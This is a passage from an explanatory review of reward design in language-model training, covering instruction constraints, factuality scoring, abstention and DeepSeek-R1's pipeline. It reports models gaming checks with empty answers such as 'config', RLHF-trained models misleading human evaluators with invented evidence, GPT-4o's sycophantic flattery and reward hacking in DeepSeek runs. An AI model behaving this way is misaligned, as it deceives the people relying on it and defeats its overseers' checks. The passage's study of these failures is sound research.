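| Preference reward | 2 | 9 |
| Combined formula | 2.5 | 3 |

Both constraint rewards score the useless answer higher, while the combined formula scores the helpful one higher. The gap between the formula's bonus and its penalty is 1.5 points, enough to make up for one failed check but not two. An answer that fails every check gets no bonus, so if the two-paragraph requirement had been the only constraint, the useless answer would have scored 0.5 and the helpful one 0.

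After 1,100 steps with this reward, the Tülu model scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval, 86.1 on IFEval and 30 on IFBench. It avoided most of the drop on AlpacaEval but kept only about a quarter of the gain on unseen constraints. The run sampled half as many answers per prompt as the main set-up, so the preference reward may not explain the whole difference. Still, the model evidently had to give up a good deal of constraint-following to keep answering well.

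### Later evidence on the loss of quality

Developers have since made constraints a regular part of reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on another family of open models, treats them as a training domain alongside mathematics, code and general chat.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, repeated the constraint training in five set-ups. They used two Qwen3 models, each with and without a reasoning stage before the answer, and the Tülu 3 8B model after DPO. GPT-5.6 Sol graded how well the answers served the request, from 1 to 10. Quality fell in all five, and the averages were:

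| Training | IFBench | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | 27.0 | 4.5 |
| Constraint reward | 44.9 | 3.0 |
| CALIF, their remedy | 34.6 | 4.6 |

Some loss of quality is unavoidable, because a response that uses only words of prime length can't explain much, and the models often ignored such constraints before training. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model passed the check both before and after training. One prompt asked the model to explain a Python function without using any word more than five times. The model passed before training with a sound three-sentence explanation, and afterwards with the single word "config".

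In the ideal case described by the KL formula, answers with equal rewards keep their relative odds, so training should not make the passing answers worse. IFBench's constraints were new to the policy, so this is not a strict test of the formula, but the result shows how far real training can depart from it. A stronger KL penalty helped little. For Qwen3-1.7B, raising β from 0.001 to 0.05 restored the original quality but cut the gain on IFBench from 19 points to less than one.

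Yoon and colleagues found the same trade-off in released models. In three pairs of OLMo 3 checkpoints, the version after RLVR met more constraints but gave worse answers than the version before, although that training also covered other tasks. When told to include exactly five numbers in an explanation, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the program's check. Three model judges gave this answer an average score of 2.00, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer to the same request without the constraint.

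Their remedy starts from a rule of probability. For a request x, a constraint c and an answer y,

log p(y | x, c) = log p(c | x, y) + log p(y | x) + a constant

The constraint reward covers only the first term, which is whether the answer meets the constraint. The second term is how likely the answer would be without the constraint, which the reference model can estimate. Rewarding that likelihood directly led Qwen3-1.7B to fill its answers with predictable repetition. They grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and their quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

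CALIF therefore favors answers whose likelihood falls within a range. The range runs from the likelihood of the reference model's answer to the full instruction up to the likelihood of its answer to the bare request. An answer inside the range earns the share of checks it passes, plus 0.1 if it passes any. An answer below the range earns only the share, and an answer above it earns nothing.

This kept quality at its starting level but gave less than half the gain in constraint-following. The bonus is too small to outweigh a failed check. If the useless answer about the wine stain fell below the range and the helpful one fell inside it, the useless one would still score higher, 1.00 to 0.77. CALIF changes only the choice between answers that pass equally many checks. It needs no preference reward, but preferences can still influence training through the reference model, as they did for the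 Tülu model.

Model judges, not people, rated quality in both studies. This hardly matters for answers like "config", but it makes the size of the average loss less certain.

### IFBench in 2026

Leading models scored below 50% on IFBench in 2025, but the best scores are now well above that. In May 2026, Ai2 ranked Grok 4.20 first with 82.9%. Three recent Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, although one of them ranked near the top of a broader capability index. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis, which runs both rankings, explained that developers concentrate on coding and tool use, and that progress there rarely improves instruction following. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page has since listed Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%.

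These scores measure only whether the checks pass. Among the frontier models that Yoon and colleagues tested, those that met more constraints tended to give worse answers. A low IFBench score may therefore mean that a model cannot follow the constraint or that it prioritizes the request when the constraint conflicts with it, and the score does not show which.

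## Factual accuracy as the reward

A program can count the paragraphs in an answer, but it can't tell whether a sentence is true by reading it. Human labellers often don't have time to tell either, so rewards based on their preferences are a weak guide to truth. An automatic reward for factual accuracy is therefore more likely to improve on human judgement than one for length or word overlap, although a model can be accurate without being useful.

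### What people miss

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how training affects people's ability to spot wrong answers. In the main task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was right. The researchers trained one version of the model with a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments, and another with a reward model fitted to people's choices on Chatbot Arena.

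In a second task, the model wrote short programs, which evaluators had ten minutes to check. The researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they designed a reward to imitate those judgements. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly tried two or three simple tests, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests available. The correlation between this reward and evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between two evaluators.

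| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Learned from Chatbot Arena choices | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two simple program tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, but people approved of the answers more often. Evaluators were wrong more than half the time when they judged answers from the model trained on the first reward. They used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, so they had not become lazier, but the arguments had become harder to fault. The original model often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence, while the trained models argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence,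 including statistics.

Wen and colleagues then repeated the training with a reward for correctness. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. In the question task, the reward depended only on which answer the policy chose, so its explanations stayed unconvincing and many evaluators answered that they were unsure. A policy trained for correctness can do badly in human comparisons even when it is more accurate, so these comparisons are a poor test of factuality rewards.

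The experiment tested small models from 2023 on two tasks, and the evaluators worked quickly. The correct answers to the passage questions also came from people, who had no time limit. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against hurried judgement than against human judgement in general, but labellers and users are usually in a hurry.

### User approval and flattery

A similar problem appeared in a commercial product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour more agreeable answers. The company believes that this and other changes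 together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI had already conceded in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI published no figures, and the update also changed the model's memory and training data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much harm the ratings did. In OpenAI's review before launch, the standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. Users' approval was part of both the reward and the test, so the test was poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to please them.

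A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so OpenAI did not conclude that it should stop using the ratings. It promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when users' ratings are good.

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

A factuality reward automates the checking that a hurried labeller skips. FActScore, a widely used version, has a language model split an answer into short, separate claims. Another model compares each claim with a Wikipedia article and decides whether the article supports it. If F of the T claims have support, the score is

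share supported = F / T

VeriScore, which Chang and colleagues used to check their BLEU-trained models, searches the web instead. Checking one biography by hand took professional fact-checkers about nine minutes and cost about $4, according to earlier work cited in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023).

This score ignores how much an answer covers. Suppose someone asks who Marie Curie was, and one model answers, "Marie Curie was a scientist. She was born in Warsaw." Both claims are true, so the answer scores 1.00. Another model describes her two Nobel Prizes, her discovery of polonium and radium, and her work with X-rays during the First World War. It makes ten claims and gets one date wrong, so it scores 0.90. The first answer gets the higher reward, even though the second is far more useful.

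An extra claim raises the expected score only if its chance of being supported is higher than the share of claims already supported. Once every claim in an answer is supported, adding another can't raise the score, and adding a doubtful one lowers it on average. A policy that maximises this reward should therefore make only the claims it is surest of.

### Early results on biographies and medicine

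Tian and colleagues avoided this outcome in their own experiments. They sampled six short answers to each medical question and ten to each biography question, then scored them all. In every pair with different scores, they treated the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one, and they trained on these pairs with DPO. All the preference labels therefore came from a narrow automatic reward.

Another version of this reward needs no source. A language model turns each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and a model answers it 20 times. The score is the share of answers that agree with the most common one. This works to the extent that a model's answers vary when it hasn't learned the fact.

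These results are for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and give the average number of right and wrong claims per answer. Llama-2-Chat is the developer's own RLHF version.

| Training | Biographies: right / wrong | Share right | Medicine: right / wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 12.2 / 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 / 6.8 | 63.5% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 19.0 / 6.4 | 74.8% | 9.6 / 5.5 | 63.6% |
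| Factuality, checked against Wikipedia | 17.1 / 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 / 3.5 | 78.3% |
| Factuality, by consistency | 11.3 / 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 / 4.8 | 70.4% |

Checking against Wikipedia cut errors by about half or more and raised the number of correct claims above the supervised model's. The consistency version also had fewer errors, but its answers contained slightly fewer correct claims than before.

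The comparison with RLHF is biased toward the factuality reward, because the factuality models had trained on exactly the two kinds of question in the test, while Llama-2-Chat had learned to handle all kinds of conversation. When Tian and colleagues gave Llama-2-Chat the same factuality training, its accuracy rose from 74.8% to 83.1% on biographies and from 63.6% to 68.2% on medicine, while the number of correct claims stayed about the same. This result is better evidence for adding a factuality reward to preference training than for replacing preference training with one.

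Human checkers confirmed the gains for an older Llama model, finding that the share of correct claims rose from 58% to 85% on biographies and from 66% to 84% on medicine. The training also changed the style of the answers, although style was not part of the reward. GPT-4 rated the new answers as less conversational than the supervised model's in 78% of 40 cases for the older model and 66% of 32 cases for Llama 2. Some biographies listed accurate facts in no natural order.

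The preferred answer in a whole-answer pair may still contain errors, which training then makes more likely. *Mask-DPO* (2025) addresses this by training only on the correct sentences of the preferred answer and the wrong sentences of the rejected one.

### Accuracy, detail and relevance

A policy has more opportunity to exploit a reward when it trains on its own new answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way on long answers in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. They had found that reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, make more factual errors than similar models without one. Across six sets of questions, 44.7% of DeepSeek-R1's claims were supported, as measured by VeriScore, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without the reasoning stage. They suspected that training on mathematics and code had neglected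 factual accuracy.

Their reward has three terms:

R = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · W

The first term is the share of claims that are supported, with 1 added to the total number of claims to avoid dividing by zero. The second term rewards detail. In the third, W is 1 if a model judge prefers the answer to the reference model's and 0 if it doesn't. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The third term is a small preference reward, which Chen and colleagues added because the other two don't measure whether an answer addresses the question. In an early run, they asked a policy who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about him, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

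The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two stages. First, the model wrote ten answers to each of about 3,000 questions and learned to imitate the most accurate one. They then trained it with GRPO on another 4,000 questions, using four answers per question. The original VeriScore took about two minutes to check an answer, so they rewrote it to run many steps at once, which cut the time to under five seconds with 32 GPUs running the checking models.

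They tried several weights. The figures come from the July 2026 version of the paper and are averages over the six sets of questions. GPT-4o judged the win rate against the starting model.

| Reward | λ | μ | Share supported | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
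| Accuracy, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Training on accuracy alone halved the unsupported claims, but the judge rated the answers worse overall. Adding the detail term improved both accuracy and detail but reduced the win rate further, because the policy padded its answers with true but general statements. The relevance term reduced accuracy only slightly and brought the win rate above 50%. Chen and colleagues chose the version with accuracy and relevance as their main model, so its reward gives no weight to detail.

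The introduction to the paper warns that a reward for accuracy alone makes answers much shorter, yet in this experiment the number of supported claims rose. The added 1 in the first term may explain the difference. Here is the formula applied to the two answers about Marie Curie and a third that gives 20 true facts about Poland, assuming that the judge prefers only the useful answer to the reference model's:

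| Answer | F / T | F / (T + 1) | With the relevance bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two safe claims | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Ten useful claims, nine of them right | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Twenty true claims off the subject | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The adjustment discourages very short answers but not irrelevant ones. In the supervised stage, the researchers selected answers by accuracy without such a reward, and supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5, which fits this explanation.

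In the invented example, the answer about Poland still wins, since the bonus is worth only a tenth of a point. A bonus that small can change which of two similarly accurate answers wins, but it can't make up for a large difference in accuracy. It was evidently large enough to help in the actual training, where the win rate recovered by 11 points.

DPO on pairs chosen for accuracy reached almost the same accuracy as the main model, 67.8%, but a win rate of only 37.8%. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to both online training and their fuller reward. The pairs were chosen without regard to relevance, so this comparison can't show how much each contributed.

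The main model's win rate also ranged from 47.1% to 65.2%, depending on the question set. Because of the cost, no people checked the answers. VeriScore supplied both the reward and the test score, though with different checking models, so some of the measured gain in accuracy could reflect what VeriScore tends to accept. The human check by Tian and colleagues makes it unlikely that such gains are wholly artificial, but it covered a different method and much shorter answers.

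For long answers, *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly combines a factuality reward with a length penalty and a preference reward model meant to keep the answers readable.

### Checking one claim instead of all of them

Checking every claim takes more work as answers get longer. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a second language model, the critic, to pick out one claim that is probably wrong. FActScore checks only that claim. If the claim is wrong, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0. If it is right, the rewards are reversed. Both models keep learning, so the critic adapts as the policy's mistakes change.

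The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on biographies of 120 people and tested it on 50 others. They compared the method with the one by Tian and colleagues, which checks everything, and with ArmoRM, a reward model for overall quality. These are the results for biographies of eight sentences:

| Training | Right claims | Wrong claims | Share right | Claims checked in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
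| ArmoRM | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | – |
| Checking every claim | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| Critic picks one claim | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

On this task, rewarding overall quality was a poor substitute for checking facts. On four-sentence biographies, ArmoRM even lowered the 8B model's accuracy, from 69.6% to 65.4%. The critic's lead over full checking is small for a test of 50 people, so its better-supported advantage is that it needed less than a fifth as many checks.

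With a perfect critic, an answer containing a single error would earn no reward. An answer with ten independent claims, each 90% likely to be right, would earn the reward only 35% of the time, while one with two such claims would earn it 81% of the time. This gives the policy a stronger incentive to say little than rewarding the share of supported claims would. Wu and colleagues told the models how many sentences to write, which limits this shortcut, and the number of right claims did not fall. It is unclear whether the method would work as well if the policy could choose how much to write. FActScore was also both the check in training and the measure of success, and it does not assess how well a biography is written.

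### Why a reward for right answers encourages guessing

In a long answer, a model can leave out what it doesn't know. When a question has one short answer, the equivalent is to reply "I don't know", and the usual reward gives no credit for that. Suppose that a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0, and the model's best guess has a chance p of being right. The expected rewards are

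guess: p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0 = p

"I don't know": 0

Guessing therefore pays whenever there is any chance of being right. If a wrong answer costs k points, the guess is worth

p − (1 − p) · k

which is above zero only if p is greater than k / (1 + k). Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose choosing a threshold t and setting the penalty to t / (1 − t), so that a guess pays exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. At 0.75 the penalty is 3, although the paper prints 2. A model that is 60% sure would then expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from guessing and would do better to admit that it doesn't know.

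Kalai and colleagues apply this argument mainly to the tests developers use to compare models. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a model grades answers on a scale, but under its instructions an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts. A model that guesses will therefore outscore one that knows just as much but admits when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few tests for invented facts would not offset the advantage of guessing, and that developers should change the scoring of the main benchmarks and state the confidence threshold in each question.

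Models would still need to abstain even with better training data. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model trained to continue text should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time.

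The proposed penalty works only if the model can roughly estimate how likely it is to be right. The argument for it establishes what an ideal test-taker would do, but experiments are needed to find out whether a trained model learns to do the same.

### Refusals before and after training

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested how a reward for correct answers affects refusals. They used o3-mini to alter competition mathematics problems to make them unanswerable, for example by deleting a number the solution needs. Two of the researchers checked 300 of the altered problems and judged 87% unanswerable. Every problem came with the instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

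Four models were trained with PPO on the original problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. All four then refused unanswerable questions much less often, and in some cases refusal rates fell by more than 80%. In one example, a problem about a run of consecutive numbers no longer stated where the run began. The trained model assumed there were 18 numbers and gave 37 as the answer.

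This also departs from the ideal case described by the KL formula, since every reply to an unanswerable question earns the same reward of 0. The training problems were all answerable, so the habit of always answering must have spread from them to unanswerable questions.

In a second set of runs, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward of 1. The table shows the results after training without and with these problems. SelfAware consists of factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located.

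| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, altered competition problems | 1% → 73% | 2% → 90% | 0% → 1% | 0% → 75% |
| Refusals, unanswerable word problems | 1% → 81% | 8% → 85% | 0% → 4% | 0% → 79% |
| Refusals, SelfAware | 1% → 94% | 9% → 99% | 16% → 35% | 1% → 70% |
| Accuracy, GSM8K | 90% → 88% | 90% → 85% | 80% → 80% | 83% → 79% |
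| Accuracy, MATH-500 | 70% → 70% | 72% → 72% | 70% → 70% | 43% → 40% |
| Accuracy, AMC 2023 | 55% → 47% | 57% → 50% | 57% → 47% | 15% → 12% |

A small change to the training data restored refusals in the three larger models but hardly affected the smallest one on mathematics. The high refusal rates on SelfAware are striking because the models had trained only on mathematics. But a model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would score 100% on this test, so they do not prove that a model can tell which questions have answers. The mathematics results are better evidence of this ability, since the models still solved most of the problems they had solved before.

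Shi and colleagues call the loss of accuracy minimal. It averaged between two and four points across their five tests of answerable problems, but the three Qwen models lost seven to ten points on the AMC problems. That test has only 40 problems, so the size of the loss is uncertain, but the way the reward works is a reason to expect some loss. If a problem has a 10% chance of being unanswerable, replying "I don't know" gets an average reward of 0.1. Attempting the problem gets an average of 0.9 times the chance of solving it if it has an answer. Giving up therefore gets more reward on average when that chance is below about 11%.

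The same calculation shows that the reward does little to discourage guessing under ordinary uncertainty. Because wrong answers are not penalized, a model with a 20% chance of solving a problem still gains by answering. The reward therefore mainly teaches a model to detect when a question lacks information. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) adds an average factuality score for the reasoning steps to the reward for a correct answer. This discourages false statements in the reasoning, but it still gives no specific credit for saying that the answer is unknown.

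## Correct final answers as the reward: DeepSeek-R1 and later recipes

Unlike a biography, which takes dozens of judgements by a model that can get any of them wrong, a mathematics problem with one numerical answer can be checked with a single comparison. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models that DeepSeek trained mainly with rewards from checking answers this way. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from its base model with this reward alone. R1 combined the same reward with example answers and, near the end, with preference rewards. DeepSeek also published scores for three checkpoints in between, which show roughly what each part of the training improved.

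### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

R1-Zero began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had only learned to continue text. DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning because it suspected that imitating human reasoning would keep the model from finding better methods. A short template asked for the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another, and each attempt earned

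reward = accuracy + format

with equal weights. For mathematics, a program compared the final answer with a stored one and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, it ran the code on test cases. The format reward only checked that the reasoning was inside its tags, and nothing graded the reasoning itself.

DeepSeek used no reward model at this stage because it had seen policies exploit such models in long training runs, and retraining them during a run would have taken substantial resources. It also tried using a model to reward individual reasoning steps but abandoned this because steps are hard to define and label, and because policies exploited that reward too. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the data because it had no dependable way to check them.

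At each step, GRPO sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions. It then gave every answer a relative score, called the advantage:

A = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and all have the right format, each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are correct, or all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that question.

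R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with only a weak KL penalty to keep it near its starting point. The penalty's weight β was 0.001. By the formula for the ideal policy, a reward one point higher would then multiply an answer's odds by e^1000, though the comparison is loose because GRPO rescales rewards. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so after the first 400 steps the penalty no longer measured distance from the original model.

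People supplied most of what the checker needed. The mathematics data, for example, consisted of 26,000 exam and competition questions with known answers. DeepSeek also found that some of the web pages used to train the base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have picked up some preferences indirectly.

### What R1-Zero gained and lost

On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Human competitors average 37.8%. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised the model's score to 86.7%. Accuracy improved most on harder problems, rising from about 55% to 90% on the top difficulty level of the MATH dataset.

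The answers also grew much longer, although no reward was based on length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent as the model learned to check its work and try other approaches. Some of the gain came from allowing longer answers. After 8,200 steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped.

DeepSeek-V3 is a useful comparison because it comes from the same base model but had conventional training, with supervised examples and preference data.

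| Benchmark | Base model | R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 15.6 | 77.9 | 39.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | – | 50.0 | 36.2 |
| Aider (editing code) | – | 12.2 | 49.6 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 87.1 | 88.8 | 88.5 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 20.1 | 30.3 | 24.9 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 58.6 | 46.6 | 86.1 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | – | 24.7 | 70.0 |
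| Arena-Hard | – | 53.6 | 85.5 |

R1-Zero was far ahead on competition problems but far behind on everything resembling an assistant's work. It scored below the base model on IFEval, so training on correct answers had weakened its ability to follow instructions. But its score rose by ten points on SimpleQA, which asks for facts it had no special training on, so not every unrewarded ability declined.

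R1-Zero's output was unpleasant to read. The model switched between English and Chinese in the middle of its reasoning, probably because its base model had been trained mostly on those two languages, and then gave the final answer without explaining it. Neither problem affected the checker's reward. The missing explanations may account for part of the low chat scores, because the judge on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard evaluated only the text after the reasoning.

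### The language-consistency reward

DeepSeek dealt with the mixed languages by adding another narrow automatic reward when it trained R1:

language reward = words of the reasoning in the target language / all words of the reasoning

It added this share directly to the other rewards. Leaving out the format reward, a correct solution with half its reasoning in the wrong language gets 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and a wrong solution entirely in the right language gets 0 + 1 = 1. Because the share can't exceed 1, a wrong answer can't outscore a correct one by being in the right language.

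The new term matters more than this example suggests, because GRPO compares answers within a group. If all 16 answers to an English question are correct and 15 are entirely in English, the remaining one gets an advantage of −3.87, whether 98% of its words are English or none are, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the difference. On problems that the policy always solves, the training signal from these two rewards depends only on language.

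To measure how the language reward affects performance, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The reward kept the language of the reasoning consistent, whereas the run without it drifted steadily towards mixed languages over about 5,000 steps. Accuracy in mathematics was about the same in both runs, and accuracy in programming was slightly lower with the reward. The supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, plots the drop in programming accuracy but gives no exact figure. Two runs of a much smaller model are also weak evidence about R1 itself.

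DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer to read text in one language. It could express that preference as a word count, but it had no such formula for readability in general, so it returned to human work for that.

### The stages of R1

DeepSeek built R1 from a mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning. Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3 are its names for the intermediate checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Starts from | Training | Rewards |
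|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Base model | Reinforcement learning, 10,400 steps | Correct answer, format |
| Dev1 | Base model | Imitation of thousands of rewritten answers | None |
| Dev2 | Dev1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems | Correct answer, format, language |
| Dev3 | Base model | Imitation of about 800,000 answers | None |
| R1 | Dev3 | Reinforcement learning, 1,700 steps | As for Dev2, plus helpfulness and safety in the last 400 steps |

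The examples for Dev1 came from R1-Zero. DeepSeek sampled several solutions to each of thousands of problems and kept those with a correct answer and a readable format. Human annotators turned some of the reasoning into a more conversational style, a language model rewrote the rest in the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek chose this style because users find first-person reasoning more engaging, so R1 says "I" where R1-Zero tended to say "we". DeepSeek warns that this may lead people to trust the model more than they should.

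Dev3 learned from a much larger set of examples. About 600,000 were reasoning problems with solutions sampled from the policy after its first round of reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek kept only the correct solutions. When a program couldn't check an answer, DeepSeek-V3 compared it with the known one. The other 200,000 examples covered writing, translation, factual questions and other general tasks, and many came from the data DeepSeek had used for DeepSeek-V3. Although this stage had no reward, the answer check still influenced Dev3 by selecting its reasoning examples.

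### Preference rewards for 400 steps

Preference rewards returned in the last stage, for which DeepSeek trained two reward models. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers to general questions. DeepSeek says that its reward models capture human preferences, but DeepSeek-V3 chose between these answers, not people. It judged each pair four times, with the order of the answers shuffled, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear winner. DeepSeek also kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length across the dataset, to prevent the length bias that Singhal and colleagues had found. In training, the helpfulness model scored only the text after the reasoning, to minimize interference with the reasoning.

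DeepSeek trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines. It doesn't say whether people or models applied the labels. Unlike the helpfulness model, the safety model scored the reasoning as well as the final answer, since harmful content can appear in either.

DeepSeek used these rewards, and the general questions they graded, only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps, which it says was to avoid over-exploitation. In a run with the helpfulness reward, the reward kept rising while the policy's performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. DeepSeek calls this reward hacking, but a loss of programming skill doesn't prove that the answers had become less helpful. Training can also harm skills that the reward doesn't measure, which could equally explain the fall. Either explanation is a reason to stop early. For writing and other tasks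 without a reliable check, DeepSeek relied on supervised examples and kept reinforcement learning short.

An outside researcher interviewed for Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* said that reward-based training suits mathematics and code better than people's reading preferences, because those preferences are too subjective.

The safety reward had limited success. Without the separate filter that DeepSeek runs on its own service, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of one set of test prompts, compared with 17.6% for DeepSeek-V3. When the testers disguised the requests to get around the models' safety training, the rates rose to 85.9% for R1 and 36.4% for V3. DeepSeek notes that better reasoning, which R1 was trained for, can make dangerous plans more workable, but the figures don't separate the effect of reasoning from that of weaker safety training.

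### Which scores moved at which stage

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| Aider | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
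| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Dev1 started from the base model, and imitating a few thousand good solutions raised its AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a partial degradation because this is 19 points below R1-Zero's score in the first two columns, but Dev1 was not trained from R1-Zero and so did not lose those points. The same examples gave Dev1 twice R1-Zero's score on AlpacaEval and 25 more points on IFEval. A few thousand examples were therefore enough to teach much of what R1-Zero lacked as an assistant.

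The step from Dev1 to Dev2 is the best test in this pipeline of how the answer check affects other properties, because Dev2 continued from Dev1 and had no preference reward. AIME rose by 15 points and AlpacaEval by 6, while Arena-Hard fell by 4 and IFEval hardly changed. Rewarding correct answers did not make the model a better assistant, but it did no clear harm to these scores either. By contrast, the constraint reward of Pyatkin and colleagues cut their model's AlpacaEval score by more than a third. One difference may be that a correct solution to a mathematics problem is usually a decent answer too, whereas a response can meet a word count and still be worthless.

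Chat scores rose most in the last stage, by 25.5 points on AlpacaEval and 16.7 on Arena-Hard. The preference rewards probably deserve most of the credit, though the general questions were added at the same time, and the other 1,300 steps may have contributed. The size of the gain also calls for caution because DeepSeek-V3 had judged the helpfulness pairs with instructions in Arena-Hard's own format, so the reward model had learned to predict something very close to what that benchmark measures. There is also some evidence from human voters, who put R1 in a tie for first place on Chatbot Arena a week after its release, in a ranking that corrects for length and formatting. Nobody ran the same test on Dev3, so the ranking doesn't show how much the preference rewards added.

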